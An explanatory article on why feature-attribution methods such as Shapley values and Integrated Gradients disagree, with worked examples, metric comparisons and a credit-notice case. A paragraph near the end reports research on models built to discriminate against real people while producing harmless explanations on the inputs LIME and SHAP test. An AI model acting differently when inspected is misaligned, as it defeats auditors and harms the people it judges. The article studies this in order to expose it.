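The second term is zero whenever x2 is 0 or 1, so all three gaps are zero and the Shapley values are (3, 0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives (3, −1, 1). Even testing every on/off combination would not reveal this term, but setting x2 to ½ would, because it raises the output from 3 to 4.5.

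### Test the disputed claim on the model

The last step is to turn "x3 mattered more than x2" into a claim about a particular change, make that change and run the model again. In the original example, f changes as follows:

| Change to one feature | Applied to x2 | Applied to x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Cut by half | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Cut by 10% | −0.1 | −0.19 |
| Double | +1 | +3 |

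The claim is true for small cuts, halving and doubling, but false for removal. Running the model cannot determine whether x2's share is ⅓ or ½, because the share depends on the rule for dividing the interaction. Few people need the share once they find the row of this table that matches their question.

Skipping this step can have serious consequences. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* discusses a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials. The study's researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that some criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how much a treatment helps patients survive. That doesn't follow, because opposite effects can cancel in a Shapley value, as they did in the earlier example with four data points. Dropping a criterion and recomputing the hazard ratio would test its effect directly.

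### Picking a favourite method or scoring the methods

The 2022 interviews and online study found that many practitioners use the method they trust most. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against always using the same method. It compared seven methods on five image networks by how well the attributions predicted changes in the output. SmoothGrad did best on three and Grad-CAM on two.

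They also measured how much attributions change when the image changes slightly. Guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient calculation, was the most stable single method on three of five networks. But Sarpong and Commey list it among the methods that fail a basic sanity check, which involves replacing the model's weights with random numbers and seeing whether the attribution changes. An attribution can evidently be stable because it hardly depends on the model. The check can rule out methods, but it can't settle most disputes, because the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all pass.

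Another response is to choose the method with the best score on a faithfulness metric, which tests attributions against the model's behaviour. A common one is infidelity. It alters the input, uses the attribution to predict the change in output, and averages the squared error:

E[ (Σ φi·Ii − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here Ii is the amount subtracted from feature i. For the three-feature example, suppose we alter one feature at a time, each equally often. A lower score is better:

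| Attribution | Remove the feature | Halve the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.185 | 0.095 |
| Gradient | 0.333 | 0.021 |

Halving the features instead of removing them reverses the whole ranking. Once we decide how to alter the input, a least-squares formula that Sarpong and Commey quote gives the attribution with the lowest infidelity. It is (3, 1, 1) for removal, which matches Occlusion-1, and (3, 1, 1.5) for halving. Choosing infidelity and its settings therefore amounts to choosing an attribution method.

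*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three popular metrics, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Sufficiency measures whether the model's score stays high when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness measures whether it falls when they are removed. For example, suppose the score is the larger of a and b, plus half of c, and all three are 1, so the score is 1.5. Keeping only a gives a score of 1, while keeping only c gives 0.5. But removing a leaves the score unchanged, because b replaces it, while removing c lowers the score by 0.5. Sufficiency therefore ranks a above c, and comprehensiveness ranks c above a.

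Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics test different claims, so the right metric depends on what the explanation is meant to show. This seems correct, and it means that users still have to decide what they want to know before they rely on a score.

Using several metrics helps only if they work differently. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) finds that metrics with similar mechanisms, such as those that alter pixels step by step, tend to rank attribution methods similarly. Metrics designed to fix the weaknesses of these metrics give notably different rankings.

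Stable rankings can mislead too. Unlike the Deletion test, the Insertion test starts from a blanked-out image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings changed much less with the choice of blank image than the Deletion test's did. But 80% of the Insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, so the stable rankings mostly reflect how the model treats such images.

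### Averaging the attributions

The average of two attributions may not answer anyone's question, even though averaging looks neutral. In the example, the average of Integrated Gradients and Shapley values is (3, 5/12, 7/12), which still adds up to 4 but corresponds to neither way of changing the features. If we also include the gradient, the average is (3, 0.61, 1.06), which mixes contributions with slopes and adds up to 4.67.

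Decker and colleagues prove what averaging can achieve for metrics based on squared errors, such as infidelity:

error of the average = average of the errors − spread

The spread measures how far the individual attributions lie from their average. When we remove features in the example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have a mean infidelity of 0.176. Subtracting the spread of 0.005 gives an infidelity of 0.171 for the average of the two attributions, which is better than their mean infidelity but worse than that of Shapley values alone.

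Their experiments with seven methods and 500 images show the same limitation. Again, lower is better:

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average never beat the best single method, but someone who doesn't know which method is best might still use it. The last column shows a weighted average, with weights chosen separately for each prediction to minimise infidelity on 50 altered images. The weighted average beat the best single method by 7% to 13% on new alterations, and it also did well when the researchers replaced pixels in other ways.

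These are improvements on the chosen metric, but the weights depend on that metric. In the three-feature example, the best mixture is 60% Shapley values and 40% gradient if the metric is based on removing features, but 30% Shapley values and 70% gradient if it is based on halving them. The first mixture gives (3, 0.7, 1.1), which predicts the effects of removal better than any of the three methods but adds up to 4.8. Decker and colleagues also warn that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over to the combination, and recommend combining diverse methods.

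Attributions with opposite signs can also cancel out when averaged. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) considers three methods that give a feature v, v and −2v. The average is zero, so the feature looks irrelevant although none of the three attributions is zero. The paper instead averages the feature's ranks by absolute size and adds a penalty when the signs disagree. This stops the feature from looking irrelevant, but it hides the most important fact, that nobody knows yet whether the feature counted for or against the prediction. Rerunning the model with that feature changed would help an applicant more.

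### Keeping only what the methods agree on

A more cautious approach is to report only what every attribution supports. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) does this for attributions that come from different models rather than different methods. It takes all the models whose error is below some limit and ranks one feature above another only if the attributions for all of these models give that order. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

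For the three attributions in the example, this rule ranks x1 above x2 and x3 but does not rank x2 against x3, which matches the interaction check. However, the result depends on which methods we include. Without Shapley values, the other two methods both rank x3 above x2, even though removing x2 has the same effect as removing x3.

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* treats strong disagreement as a warning that a single explanation needs further checks, but notes that methods that agree closely can still be wrong. For 3·x1 + 6·x2·(1 − x2)·x3, Shapley values and Occlusion-1 both give (3, 0, 0). A user might conclude that x2 has no influence, even though halving x2 raises the output by half.

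Developers who can still change the model can also train it so that attribution methods agree more. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) add a training penalty for differences between two methods' attributions. On three datasets, this made the two methods agree more on new data, and the improvement extended to methods not used in the penalty. However, there was a trade-off between agreement and the model's performance.

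Such training may produce a simpler model, but agreement alone doesn't show that it has. If our example model learned x2·x3 instead of x2·x3², Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would agree exactly, and the interaction would be just as large. Measuring the gaps again after training would be safer.

### When the party that chooses the method benefits from the answer

So far we have assumed that the person choosing the method wants an accurate answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this a cooperative context and gives debugging and scientific research as examples. A bank that explains a refusal to an applicant who might sue is in an adversarial context. It has reasons to prefer an explanation that the applicant can't contest.

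The bank can also get one without lying, by choosing the method and its settings, the comparison data, or the model itself. In one of their simulated examples, changing the comparison data from one population group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. In another experiment, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions for a diabetes dataset, but their SHAP values could be quite different even when the predictions agreed. Thackshanaramana found much the same for trees and logistic regression.

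A US credit example from Shanklin and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The lender's notice gives two reasons:

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
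|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under a ranking by Shapley values, the notice lists late payments and inquiries. Under a ranking by single corrections, it lists the other two, so the notices share no reasons. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, nothing in the first notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

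This example is close to practice. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure. Under the official commentary on the US rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the commentary doesn't require a particular method or explain how to rank factors that interact.

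Correcting one factor at a time isn't always the better choice. If a penalty of 4 applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one alone changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule, but they do find good grounds for choosing the baseline. One method suggested in the commentary compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, which supports using a barely approved applicant as the baseline. The Wells Fargo researchers, by contrast, illustrated their procedure with a more favourable profile.

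Some providers could go further and design a model to look harmless. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so the explanations show nothing wrong. Günther and colleagues cite later work in which developers build models that always come with harmless explanations, and a result showing that explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

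Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can run the model to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly on data the examiner chose, for example by comparing error rates between groups. This is good advice about attributions the provider supplies, but their conclusion that explanations are then useless goes too far. An examiner who can run the model can also compute attributions, and these may suggest what to test.

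Applicants usually can't run the model, so they depend on what the lender tells them. A regulator could require the lender to commit to a method, baseline and settings before it scores anyone, and to report both measurements from the interaction check. This would stop the lender from choosing a convenient explanation for each applicant, though it would not stop it from using a model designed to deceive.

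### What to report

In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Here is how someone could fill it in for Integrated Gradients in the three-feature example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | 3·x1 + x2·x3², explained on its own scale at (1, 1, 1) |
| 2. Features and display | Three separate features, with signs, not rescaled |
| 3. Baseline | (0, 0, 0) |
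| 4. Meaning of an absent feature | It has its baseline value |
| 5. Path or sampling | Straight line, 100 steps, slopes at the midpoints |
| 6. Properties | Satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy property, but not demand monotonicity |
| 7. Numerical error | Total of 3.99998 instead of 4, no random sampling |
| 8. Sanity check | Changing the model's coefficients changes the attribution |
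| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.185 for single removals; moving the inputs by up to 0.01 changes each contribution by at most about 0.03 |
| 10. Known problems | x2 and x3 interact, so their order depends on the method |

The checklist is short enough to use, and its first five items would prevent many disagreements. The ninth needs care because the metric has to match the kind of attribution. In their example, Sarpong and Commey report Shapley values for a credit model and score them by adding Gaussian noise to the inputs. Their formula for the best attribution shows that this test favours smoothed slopes, so the score is weak evidence of whether the Shapley values divide the prediction correctly.

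The list also has no item for attributions the analyst computed but left out, or for who chose the method and when. A lender could complete all ten items for the credit notice above without mentioning the applicant's use of credit. If the notice had one more line giving the effect of correcting each factor alone, the applicant would know to check that entry.
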